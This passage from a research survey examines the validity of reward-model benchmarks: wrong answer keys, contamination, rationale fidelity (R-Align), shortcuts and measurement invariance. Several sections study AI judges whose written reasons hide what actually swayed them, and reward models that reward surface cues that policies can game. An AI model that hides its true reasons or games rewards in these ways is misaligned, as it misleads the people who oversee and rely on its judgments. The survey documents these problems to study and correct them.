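| RewardBench | Chat-Hard | 41 | 10% |
| RewardBench | Reasoning | 4 | under 1% |

In the table, the answer keys that rely on a program's checks are not the cleanest. Precise instruction following uses such a program and has the highest share of flags in RewardBench 2. Unit tests decide the key for RM-Bench's code items, and the audit flags 10 to 12% of those items. In the JavaScript item, the prompt asks for two counts. The program the key marks as correct ends with `return (evenCount, oddCount)`, which in JavaScript returns only the second count. The rejected program returns both.

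These shares only roughly estimate the error rate, because some flags are false alarms and the audit misses some bad items. Land and Bikel themselves read every non-GPQA item with a Δℓ above 0.05. Only 63 of RewardBench 2's 139 flagged items exceed that threshold, including 8 of the 23 in precise instruction following. They judged about half of the 20 in Factuality to be real errors.

### Three ways a key goes wrong

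Answer keys are most often wrong because the benchmark labels answers by how they were constructed rather than by how good they are. One RM-Bench prompt asks for a Java solution that decides whether a number is a power of three. The answer marked correct describes a trick in one sentence and contains no Java. The rejected answer is a complete, working program, but its explanation calls the constant 1162261467 the twentieth power of three when it is the nineteenth. The key favors the first answer because it has no mistake, although someone who asked for a program would have no use for it. RM-Bench's hard pairs match a short correct answer with a long, formatted incorrect one, and shortening the correct answer sometimes removes what the user asked for.

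RewardBench's Chat-Hard section has a similar problem. In one example, a user's 3D prints keep coming loose from the printing surface. The answer marked correct says the surface may not be smooth enough and advises using a smooth one. The rejected answer recommends a glue stick, a hotter bed, slower printing and a wider base. The labeling rule counts this answer as off-topic because it was generated from a slightly altered prompt, even though it solves the user's problem better. RewardBench 2's Focus domain uses the same kind of rule.

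Some answer keys also contain errors copied from older tests. In a JudgeBench item, a hawk drops its prey from 180 metres and the question asks how far the prey travels along its curved path. The correct length is 209.1 metres, but the key changed to 198.7 when the original problem was turned into a multiple-choice question for MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. JudgeBench copied that key, so a reward model loses the point if it prefers the answer 202.7 to the answer 198.7, even though both are wrong.

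Other items have no single best answer. RewardBench includes a request for a slogan for an environmental charity. Its answer key lists "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time" as right and "Preserving Nature's Symphony: Harmonizing for Wildlife Conservation" as wrong. Such a pair may do little harm in training, where noise averages out over many examples, but a benchmark counts any disagreement with the key as an error.

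The flags leave out some of the worst cases. Every generative model disagreed with the answer key on 27 items, which Land and Bikel had to drop before fitting because a curve can't be fitted to an item that all models answer the same way. The Java item is one of them. Most of the others also come from RM-Bench's hard chat pairs, including two in which the key ranks a one-sentence summary of how to cook snails above a full recipe.

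### Could the strong models be wrong?

The audit uses 114 language models to find errors and one of them, GPT-5.4, to confirm them. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, and 98 of the top 100 judgments still held up. That rules out a problem with one model's answers, but not a bias that GPT-5.4 shares with other strong models. GPT-5.4 also wrongly judged the key correct on an item that asked for ten palindromes, after apparently accepting other models' miscounts.

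The panel is also less varied than its size suggests, because models share training data and methods. Land and Bikel excluded near-duplicates, but the patterns of right and wrong answers in some remaining pairs of models correlate at up to 0.78. This doesn't seem to be a fatal problem, because precision in the top 100 was 97% with half the models and still 85% with only 15.

A harder problem is that strong models can agree on a wrong answer. GPQA Diamond gives some idea of how often this happens, because experts wrote its questions and two other experts had to answer each one correctly. The audit still flagged 6 of the 165 items it fitted. On these, weak models seem to guess while stronger ones choose the same plausible wrong answer, so accuracy falls as ability rises, as it would if the key were wrong. If all of GPQA's keys are right, the false-alarm rate on hard questions is about 4%. A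 flagged share of 4 or 5%, like that of RewardBench's safety items, is therefore weak evidence of wrong keys, but 21% or 32% is much harder to explain as false alarms.

Strong models may also share biases. On three RM-Bench maths items where every generative model disagreed with the key, both answers reach the same correct result, and the main difference is that the rejected one has better mathematical formatting. RM-Bench tests whether judges are swayed by presentation, so on its hard pairs an audit by a panel of language models could mistake the panel's bias for an error in the key. Land and Bikel's own reading of the items helps distinguish the two, because they called those three maths items subjective, whereas anyone can see that the Java program is missing.

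Even for the Java item, whether the key is right depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The key is defensible if the aim is to measure correctness, because the short answer contains no false statement, but it is plainly wrong if the aim is to measure understanding of what the user meant. Many of the flags on RM-Bench's chat items are disputes of this kind, and they count against reading a higher RM-Bench score as better judgment of what users want.

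Newer benchmarks still rely on model judges for their keys. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (November 2026) tests reward models on long research reports and takes its key from scores by Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini. To address circularity, it leaves both judges out of the main comparison and points out that scalar reward models, which are built differently, rank consistently across its parts. It also excludes pairs whose scores differ by more than 10 points out of 100. This makes the test harder, but it keeps the close pairs, where a judge's error is most likely to change which report the key marks as better.

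### A reward model that agrees with the wrong keys

Items with bad keys also help check the models, because a reward model that judges well should usually reject a wrong key. A high rate of agreement is therefore suspicious. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in Malik and colleagues' comparison, agreed with the flagged keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Reward models showed no such pattern on the multiple-choice science and maths questions.

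Land and Bikel offer two explanations. One is *contamination*, meaning that test items or close copies of them were in the training data. A model can then learn the key's answers, including the wrong ones. This is plausible because the Skywork team gathered its pairs from more than 40 public sources, and the benchmarks draw on much of the same material.

To avoid contamination, Liu and colleagues on the Skywork team removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched prompts and answers for runs as short as five words, had a language model sort through the matches, and found no real contamination among the new matches. But a search for shared words can miss a paraphrase, and outsiders can't repeat it without the training data, which Land and Bikel say Skywork hasn't released for this generation. For such cases, Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement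 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes testing a model on slightly altered questions. Even a large change in the model's score wouldn't prove contamination, though.

The other explanation is over-optimization to the benchmark. Developers try many data mixtures and settings, and if they keep whatever raises their benchmark scores, the model gradually picks up the quirks of the answer keys without training on a test item. Liu and colleagues chose between versions of their model using their own human-checked data, which counts against this explanation, but they also tracked the average score on six public benchmarks during training. RewardBench 2 wasn't among them because it hadn't come out yet.

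These explanations can't be told apart by a model's answers alone. A reward model that has memorized the Java pair will choose the sentence without a program, and so will one whose developers tuned it to favour short answers on RM-Bench. Telling them apart would require the training data and a record of how the developers chose the final model.

Another comparison makes simple contamination less convincing. Liu and colleagues also trained Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as the Llama version, on the same 26 million pairs. It scores 70.1 on RM-Bench's hard pairs, against 86.5 for the Llama version. Leaked items in the shared data should have helped both models, so either the Llama model learned much more from them or something else contributed to its higher score.

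Part of the pattern may also have an innocent explanation. Land and Bikel note that a model can share a benchmark's labelling rule for other reasons, and scores on the Focus domain suggest that this happens. The Skywork model scores 98.4% there, missing about 8 of 495 items. The audit flagged 42 Focus items, so the model must match the key on at least 34 of them. But the older URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scores 97.6% and must match the key on at least 30, so the Skywork model's Focus score is hardly unusual.

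Training data could account for this. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting point, and the best model trained on one public dataset scored 71.3 on Focus, while the best trained on Skywork's 2024 data scored 93.7. The Skywork data are older than RewardBench 2, so they can't contain its answers. Models trained on them probably learn to prefer strictly on-topic answers, which the Focus key marks as correct. That preference can't explain the whole 78%, however, because RM-Bench supplies about 70% of the flagged items on the preference benchmarks.

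### Signs of fitting to the first RewardBench

Contamination has happened in this field before, apparently by accident. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes how the first version of its dataset overlapped with RewardBench. A search for shared runs of more than seven words found 5,402 contaminated prompts before cleaning and 445 after. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which generated some of the data, had been trained on the RewardBench prompts and reproduced them. When the Skywork team retrained its models on the cleaned data, the models' scores went up. Overlap in prompts therefore doesn't always inflate a score, perhaps because knowing the question is less useful than knowing which answer the key marks as better.

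Developers across a field can also fit their models to the same benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that reward models' scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 matched less closely for outside models than for models they had trained themselves without tuning them to either benchmark. They take this as a possible sign that developers had fitted the outside models to the first RewardBench. This evidence is weak, because Malik and colleagues also trained some deliberately bad models on flipped preferences, and very low scorers can make two benchmarks appear to agree more closely.

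Liu and colleagues similarly found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on newer benchmarks didn't consistently rise with them. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared the same base model or had very similar training data. Such a leaderboard can look like steady progress by many teams even though most of its entries are variations on one approach.

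### How far wrong keys can move a lead

Suppose that a share w of a benchmark's keys are wrong. Let p be a model's accuracy on the sound items and q the rate at which it agrees with the wrong keys. The lead of model A over model B is then

$$\text{lead} = (1 - w)(p_A - p_B) + w\,(q_A - q_B)$$

If wrong answer keys affect all models alike, they slightly shrink the better model's lead but leave it ahead. On two-answer items, a model that is right with probability p on every item agrees with a wrong key with probability 1 − p. If a fraction w of the keys are wrong, this multiplies the lead by 1 − 2w, so with 5% wrong keys a true lead of 2 points appears as 1.8.

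Wrong keys can distort a comparison between models that match them at different rates. Suppose two models are equally accurate on the correctly keyed items, but one matches the wrong keys 78% of the time and the other 38%. If 5% of the keys are wrong, the first model leads by 0.05 × 40, or 2 points, without judging any better. If each item has only two answers, correcting the keys would put the first model 2 points behind.

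For RewardBench 2, the effect of wrong keys depends on how many of the flags are real errors. The headline score gives its six domains equal weight. If every flag is an error, and the Ties domain, which the audit didn't cover, has none, then wrong keys affect about 9.4% of the score. If only the flags with a Δℓ above 0.05 are errors, the share is 4.1%, and if half of those are false alarms, it is about 2%. With the same 40-point gap in agreement, wrong keys would contribute 3.8, 1.6 or 0.8 points, respectively. The gap is probably smaller on this benchmark, because many reward models agree with the flagged keys in Focus. Still, wrong keys could easily account for a one-point lead, and could account for a two-point lead if most of the flags are right.

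The Skywork model, for example, scores 84.1, two points ahead of LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a generative reward model that checks answers against rubrics. It leads by 66.3 to 54.4 in precise instruction following, which adds 2 points to the average. The two models' advantages in the other five domains almost exactly cancel, so the whole lead comes from 19 items in the domain with the largest share of flagged keys.

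The audit flagged 23 items in that domain. If LMUnit agreed with them at the 38% rate of Skywork's peers, the difference would account for about 9 of the 19 items in the lead. If only the 8 strongest flags are errors, the difference would account for about 3. Wrong keys in this domain could therefore explain a good part of the lead, but probably not all of it. Land and Bikel have published the items they consider mislabelled or subjective, so anyone with the two models' item-by-item results could settle the question by rescoring both models without those items.

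## Correct choices made for the wrong reasons

Even when the answer key is right, a reward model can match it without judging what the item is meant to test. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation and feels terrible about it. Answer A sympathises and offers three gentle suggestions as bullet points. Answer B explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. A generative reward model correctly picks A, but its rationale is that bullet points are easier to scan than a dense paragraph. The reference rationale is that A acknowledges the user's feelings.

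A reward model might choose the kinder of two responses because it is kinder or because it has bullet points. The benchmark awards the same point either way, but a policy trained on the scores of a model that favors bullet points could learn to add them without writing kinder responses. So a benchmark score supports a claim about judgment only if the correct choices come from the quality being judged. Psychologists ask for evidence of this link, which they call response-process evidence.

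### Equal scores, different policies

Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models with almost equal benchmark accuracy. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose language model, and RRM-32B is a larger one trained specifically to judge answers. On HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs with preferences and comments from human annotators, Qwen3-14B scored 74.1 and RRM-32B scored 74.7. Their scores on PPE's human votes were 65.2 and 65.1. On RewardBench 2, they scored 87.9 and 88.5 after Lai and colleagues split each four-answer item into three pairs and dropped the Ties domain.

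Each model was then used to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO, under the same settings. For every prompt, the policy received +1 if the reward model preferred its answer to one written in advance by another language model, and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of maths, science, coding, instruction following and chat kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the reward model, but collapsed with RRM-32B.

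To find out why, Lai and colleagues looked at the rationales. Gemini-3-Pro, a strong Google model, compared each one with a reference rationale. It picked out the reasons that decided the matter in the reference and checked whether the reward model had named them. A vague remark such as "A is more detailed" failed. This gives three measures:

- **Label accuracy** is the share of all items on which the verdict matches the key, which is ordinary benchmark accuracy.
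- **Spurious correctness** is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the real reason.
- **The fidelity score** is the share of all items on which both the verdict and the rationale pass.

On 100 typical HelpSteer3 items, Qwen3-14B gets about 74 verdicts right, but its rationale fails on about 30 of those. Its spurious correctness is therefore 30/74, or about 40%, and its fidelity, the share of all items with both a correct verdict and a sound rationale, is 44%. RRM-32B gets about 75 right, but its rationale fails on 44 of them, so its spurious correctness is 59% and its fidelity is 31%.

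The table gives spurious correctness, in percent, for these two models and some stronger judges from 2025.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, pairs | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 24.9 | 13.9 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 12.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

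All six have a label accuracy between 74 and 80 on HelpSteer3, so accuracy barely separates models whose rationales differ enormously.

### Seven reward models

Lai and colleagues also correlated each measure with the average score of the policies trained with the reward models. The published figures are consistent with a set of seven reward models: RRM-32B and six versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The last two columns of the table exclude RRM-32B and use the published scores of the other six.

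| Benchmark | Label accuracy | Fidelity | Label accuracy, six models | Fidelity, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2, pairs | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts policy quality better than accuracy does when RRM-32B is excluded, but on HelpSteer3 its advantage nearly disappears. The claim that accuracy hardly predicts policy quality therefore depends heavily on one reward model. Also, with only seven points, an observed correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9.

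RRM-32B may also have trained a bad policy for reasons unrelated to its rationales. It differs from Qwen3-14B in size and training, and Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy. Malik and colleagues found that using a reward model from a different family than the policy can hurt performance. The collapse may also be less severe than it sounds, because the correlations are consistent only if the RRM-32B policy averaged about 54.8, slightly above the untrained policy's 53.9. Either the collapse mostly erased earlier gains, or that average was measured before the policy reached its lowest point.

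### Rewarding the rationale as well

R-Align, the proposed remedy, also trains the reward model on its reasons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a generative reward model receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. Under R-Align, it receives 1 only if the verdict is correct and a grader finds that the rationale matches the reference. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did the grading during training because Gemini-3-Pro was too expensive.

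| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy, pairs | HelpSteer3 accuracy | HelpSteer3 spurious correctness | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7 | 72.9 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 89.2 | 72.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 89.8 | 73.1 | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9 | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 88.1 | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 92.0 | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

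These comparisons are more informative than the one with RRM-32B because each group of three starts from the same model. Training the 8B model on verdicts raised its RewardBench 2 accuracy by 6.5 points, but the policy trained with it was no better. At both sizes, the policy average was about 2 points higher with R-Align than with training on verdicts.

Most of the policies' improvement came on chat tests. With the 14B R-Align model as the judge, the policy rose from 26.5 to 60.2 on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, but slipped by about a point or less on two maths competitions. Higher fidelity didn't always go with a better policy. Training the 14B model on verdicts lowered its fidelity on all three benchmarks, including from 44.5 to 40.1 on HelpSteer3, but the policy that used it as the judge did slightly better.

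R-Align also gives the reward model more information. The reward model could learn from reference rationales that Gemini-3-Pro, a stronger model, wrote for the training data, while the version trained on verdicts got only a right-or-wrong signal for each item. The gain could come from this extra information even if spurious reasons hadn't limited the other version.

### Who decides what the right reason is

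Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference rationales for the benchmarks and then graded other models against them. For RewardBench 2 and PPE it had only the verdict, so Lai and colleagues told it which answer had won and asked it to explain why. They instructed it to cite tone, brevity or formatting if it found no material difference. Some references may therefore cite the surface features that the measure is supposed to detect. Nobody recorded why the Chatbot Arena visitors whose votes PPE uses voted as they did. Where RewardBench 2's answer key is wrong, the reference is a rationale for a wrong verdict. The HelpSteer3 references are safer because Gemini-3-Pro wrote them by combining human annotators' comments.

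Gemini-3-Pro's very low rates are unsurprising, since it wrote the references and its rationales are likely to resemble them. But GPT-5 and Claude also score well, and Lai and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that most items have one main reason that a good judge will find. They also had people regrade 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales, and Gemini-3-Pro's grades matched the human grades with an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. This supports the grading, but it doesn't establish that the references were right, because the people were comparing rationales with those references.

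*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared models' critiques with those written by HelpSteer3's annotators. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 34%, and a small specialised reward model with 44%. *R-Align*'s test on the same dataset found a rate of only 12% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, but the grading rules differ, so the use of human-written references may not explain the whole gap. On maths problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely than in a choice between two responses, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

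Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split annotators' comments into separate points and counted how many each of 19 models recovered. One item asked for advertisements for a game called "Tips" with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the right answer, but o3 counted the characters and noticed that the other answer never named the product, while o3-mini praised the emoji and a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters". Across the benchmark, the two had similar accuracy, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the human points. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of them. Their other reasons weren't necessarily wrong, because the measure gives no credit for sound reasons that no annotator wrote down.

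The same paper has the best independent support for R-Align's training result. When a reward model was trained on verdicts alone, the share of human points it recovered fell from 25% to 21%, while rewarding reasons too raised it to 37%. Training on verdicts also increased the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%. Wang, Liu and colleagues then compared only one pair of policies, one trained with each reward model. The policy from the reward model trained on reasons scored higher on creative writing, 69.1 to 62.0, and on hard prompts, 21.2 to 19.1, though the margins of error on hard prompts overlapped.

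Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) independently tested the 8B R-Align model in *Judging the Justification*, with less encouraging results. It scored 72.8 on RM-Bench, slightly below the 73.5 scored by a Qwen3-8B model that they had trained on verdicts alone, with far less data. They also argue that agreement with a reference is the wrong standard, because a rationale can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on unsupported claims.

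### Whether the written reason caused the verdict

All these measures grade what a reward model writes, which may not be what caused its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls an explanation faithful only if it reflects the features of the text that determined the judge's ranking. An explanation can therefore be convincing but unfaithful, and a model can give a bad explanation for a verdict it reached for good reasons.

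Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, told six language models that one of two answers dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped these false labels without changing the answers. On 100 pairs of factual explanations, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, yet GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its reasons. On creative writing, the swap changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first answer by 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates either. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 often mentioned the dates when judging factual answers, but the labels still swayed them. These are older general-purpose models, and reward-model benchmarks don't attach such labels, but the experiment shows that a model's stated reasons can leave out a strong influence on its choice.

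A model's rationales can also improve without its verdicts matching them. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for its rationales, it began giving verdicts that contradicted those rationales. Their method, like R-Align, therefore also requires a correct verdict.

A better test is to edit the answers and check whether the rationale changes. Sun and colleagues did this for 1,000 pairs, changing one answer in each so that an important point no longer held. Without their training method, Llama-3.1-8B still repeated a claim the edit had made false in 34% of cases, compared with 11% with the method. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 31% to 7%. The new rationales are clearly more responsive to the evidence, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the rationales reflect how the model reached its decision.

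### Shortcuts in scalar reward models

A scalar reward model outputs only a score, so there is no stated reasoning to check. In an example from *Probing Preference Representations*, RM-Mistral-7B scores a short, correct answer about mitochondria at 1.23 and a long, wrong one at −0.92. It may have favoured correctness, brevity or both. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations can identify correct answers 75% of the time and wordy ones 81% of the time. The representations therefore contain information about both, but the model may not use both to score answers.

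Editing answers can also test explanations of a reward model's choices. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o why three scalar reward models had preferred one answer to another. A language model then rewrote both answers, adding the feature GPT-4o had cited to the losing one and removing it from the winning one. If GPT-4o was right, the losing answer's score should rise and the winning answer's should fall. Both happened for only 35 to 38% of its reasons. Clumsy rewriting may explain some failures, but plausible explanations like these are clearly unreliable.

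He and colleagues then trained a model to propose reasons that pass this test, and used it to look for shortcuts in RM-Mistral-7B. Besides padding, they found signs that the reward model favours polished wording, repetition of the user's own details, mentions of loosely related uses, forceful phrasing and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. Training it on examples in which the worse answer had these features raised its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, from 70.2 to 78.7, compared with 76.2 for the same amount of ordinary preference data. Accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 63.5 to 62.2, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the improvement.

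Some reward models hardly use the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the problem statement barely changed the scores of leading reward models, while altering numbers or breaking the flow of a solution changed them a lot. A model like this can still reject many wrong solutions, because errors often make a solution incoherent, but it can't determine whether a coherent solution answers the user's question.

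DPO policies have a further weakness as reward models. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary scalar reward models and DPO-style ones from the same six language models, on the same data. The DPO-style models were less robust when the test answers had been paraphrased or translated, though they did as well or better on new subjects such as maths and code.

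The difference comes from how each type computes its score. A scalar reward model computes r(x, y) = u · h(x, y), where h is the language model's internal representation of prompt x and answer y, and u is a learned list of weights. Two answers that mean the same thing tend to have similar representations, so raising one score usually raises the other. A DPO policy's score depends on the probability of the exact tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, so training can raise the score of one wording while leaving a paraphrase's score unchanged or lowering it.

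Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that DPO policies judge worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The DPO-style models classified routes on new networks correctly 99.3% of the time but couldn't produce a single valid route, so judging answers well didn't require being able to produce them.

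Reducing a reward model's reliance on shortcuts can raise its benchmark accuracy. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on answers edited to be better or worse in one real quality, such as factual accuracy. It also paired answers with an unrelated question and labelled them a tie, so that the models would learn not to reward style alone. Average RewardBench accuracy rose by up to 5.4 points. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) encouraged the reward model to rely on the parts of an answer that reflect the prompt's intent, and raised accuracy from 83.2 to 86.8. So a higher score sometimes comes from better reasons, but the score alone can't distinguish these cases from those where verdict-only training made the reasons worse.

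Some parts of a benchmark are also more open to shortcuts than others. *UNMASK* (2026) searches RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict which answer is correct. In the Safety subset, answers with an apologetic refusal have 161 times the odds of being correct compared with answers without one. That cue is partly legitimate, since the correct answer is supposed to decline. In Focus, length and formatting identify many of the wrong answers. In precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate features predicts the correct answer.

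The Skywork model from Malik and colleagues' comparison does far better in Safety and Focus than in precise instruction following. Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if counting words and avoiding letters were harder for a reward model than recognising a refusal. Removing the cues from the Safety and Focus answers and scoring the model again would help distinguish these explanations.

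## Measurement invariance, and whether gains carry over between domains

Two groups can score differently on a test because they differ in the ability it measures or because the test favors one of them. If reward models built on Llama beat those built on Qwen on some items, they may be better judges, or they may score higher because Llama generated most of the right answers. Psychometricians separate these cases by checking whether a test works the same way for every group, a property they call measurement invariance. Similarly, within a benchmark, a gain in one domain is evidence about another only if the two domains measure something in common.

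### The definition and its levels

The psychologist William Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993. In the notation of Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a test is invariant if

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y) \quad \text{for all scores, every level } y \text{ and every group } g$$

X is the score, ξ is the test-taker's level of the construct, and F is the distribution of scores. In words, test-takers with the same level of the construct have the same chance of getting each score, regardless of group. The groups can still differ in their average level of the construct, and so in their average scores.

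To check this, researchers often fit a simple model to each item:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

The loading λ is how much the item's score rises when the construct rises by one unit. The intercept α is the expected score when the construct is at zero, and ε is noise. Invariance comes in levels, and each level in the table includes the requirements of the one above it.

| Level | What the groups must share | What a researcher can compare |
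|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which construct | The general structure, but no numbers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences within each group, and how the construct relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average levels of the construct |

Meredith's definition is slightly stricter than scalar invariance, because the noise must also have the same distribution in every group.

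Suppose that, for one prompt, a reward model gives each plain answer a score equal to its true quality. If the model adds 1 point for headings and bullet points, the loadings for plain and formatted answers match but the intercepts don't. The model still ranks answers correctly within each style, but it scores a formatted answer of quality 1.5 above a plain answer of quality 2. If formatting also halves the loading, a 2-unit improvement in quality raises a plain answer's score by 2 points and a formatted answer's by only 1, so the same score gap corresponds to different quality gaps in the two styles.

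### When a single item fails

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of measurement invariance on a single item. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the item-response formula from the audit of answer keys gives a success rate of 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Groups A and B both have ability θ = 0, and the item's discrimination a is 1 for both. Its difficulty b is 0 for group A but 1 for group B, perhaps because B got a clumsy translation. A succeeds 1/(1 + e⁰) = 50% of the time and B succeeds 1/(1 + e¹) = 27% of the time. Since the groups are equally able, this gap means the item shows DIF. The table adds two more groups.

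| Group | Ability | Difficulty for this group | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| C | −1 | 0 | 27% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Groups B and C both trail A by 23 points. Group C is less able than A, but the item is no harder for its members than for members of A with the same ability. Group D does as well as A only because its higher ability makes up for the item being harder for that group. So raw accuracy alone doesn't show whether invariance holds. A researcher has to compare test-takers of equal ability, and ability can't be observed directly.

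A raw gap between groups can also be weaker evidence than it looks. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalyses POPQUORN, a dataset of text ratings that records annotators' demographics. Under the original style of analysis, Black annotators' ratings were 0.18 higher than the reference group's, with a p-value of about 0.00004. When the analysis allowed for differences between individual annotators, the gap was similar, at 0.19, but its standard error more than tripled and the p-value rose to 0.24. Because each annotator rates many texts, a few people with unusual ratings can create an apparent difference between groups.

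### Reward models as test-takers, and as instruments

In a reward-model benchmark, the reward models are the test-takers and the items are the questions. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able models from two groups pass it at different rates. The groups could be models with different training data or starting models. One plausible cause of DIF is that reward models slightly favour text from their own starting model or its relatives, which Malik and colleagues found when they had their reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. A Llama-based reward model might therefore be more likely to pass an item if Llama wrote the right answer. Malik and colleagues didn't match the reward models on ability or test individual items, so their finding is a reason to look for DIF but doesn't establish it.

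Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, did run a formal test, although on language models. They used results from 81 models on HarmBench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. Following the Mantel-Haenszel method, they sorted the models into three bands by estimated tendency to refuse, then compared OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11 on each item within each band. To find how large a difference chance could produce, they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no differential item functioning (DIF).

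A handful of items were flagged, but most of the flags disappeared when Stewart and colleagues matched models on the relevant kind of request instead of on the overall score. If one company's models were better at refusing copyright requests and the other's were better at refusing direct requests for harm, two models with the same overall score would differ on both kinds of item, and matching them on that score would make the items look like the cause. Stewart and colleagues can't rule out real differences between the developers, and 11 models spread over three bands leave little power to detect them.

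In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 language models on translated maths and knowledge questions. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as *anchors* to align each language's difficulty scale with the English one. Any other item whose difficulty still shifted was a candidate for differential item functioning (DIF). After correcting for the number of tests, they flagged 48.3% of the maths items and 31.8% of the knowledge items. The method assumes that the anchors themselves haven't shifted, so if translation made every item equally harder, the results would wrongly show lower ability. Even so, the finding suggests caution with M-RewardBench, which translates RewardBench's prompts. A reward model's lower score in another language could reflect worse judgment in that language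 or changes in the items.

A reward model can also be the instrument, in which case it measures answers, and the groups are answers in different styles. Invariance requires that equally good answers get the same distribution of scores whether they are short, long or full of headings. Researchers can rewrite an answer in a new style and keep its content, which gives them an advantage over psychologists, who can't move a person from one demographic group to another.

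The closest formal test is *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), which had nine language models answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments written by people, such as whether the comment was insulting or called for violence. The study fixed each comment's hatefulness at the value that human ratings implied, then estimated whether each model became stricter or more lenient depending on whom the comment targeted. Of the 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 showed a significant shift at p < 0.1, a threshold at which chance would produce only about 13. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

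The test shows that the models' ratings shift between groups relative to human ratings. It can't show whether the models or the people are closer to the truth, because the human ratings define the scale. Testing a reward model against human votes would have the same problem, since the voters may have their own style preferences.

### Annotators as respondents

Annotators can be treated as survey respondents, with the instructions and pairs of answers as their questionnaire. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an instruction to choose the more "helpful" answer. One annotator may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. If whole groups read the word differently, even configural invariance fails, because the same choice reflects a different construct in each group.

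Checking whether annotators are consistent won't show whether they disagree because they want different things or because they read the question differently. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will make the same choices next month. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing for differential item functioning (DIF), comparing factor structure between groups, or asking annotators how they understood the instruction. The cause matters to a developer because annotators who want different things may need different reward models, while those who read the question differently need a better question.

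### Which studies test invariance

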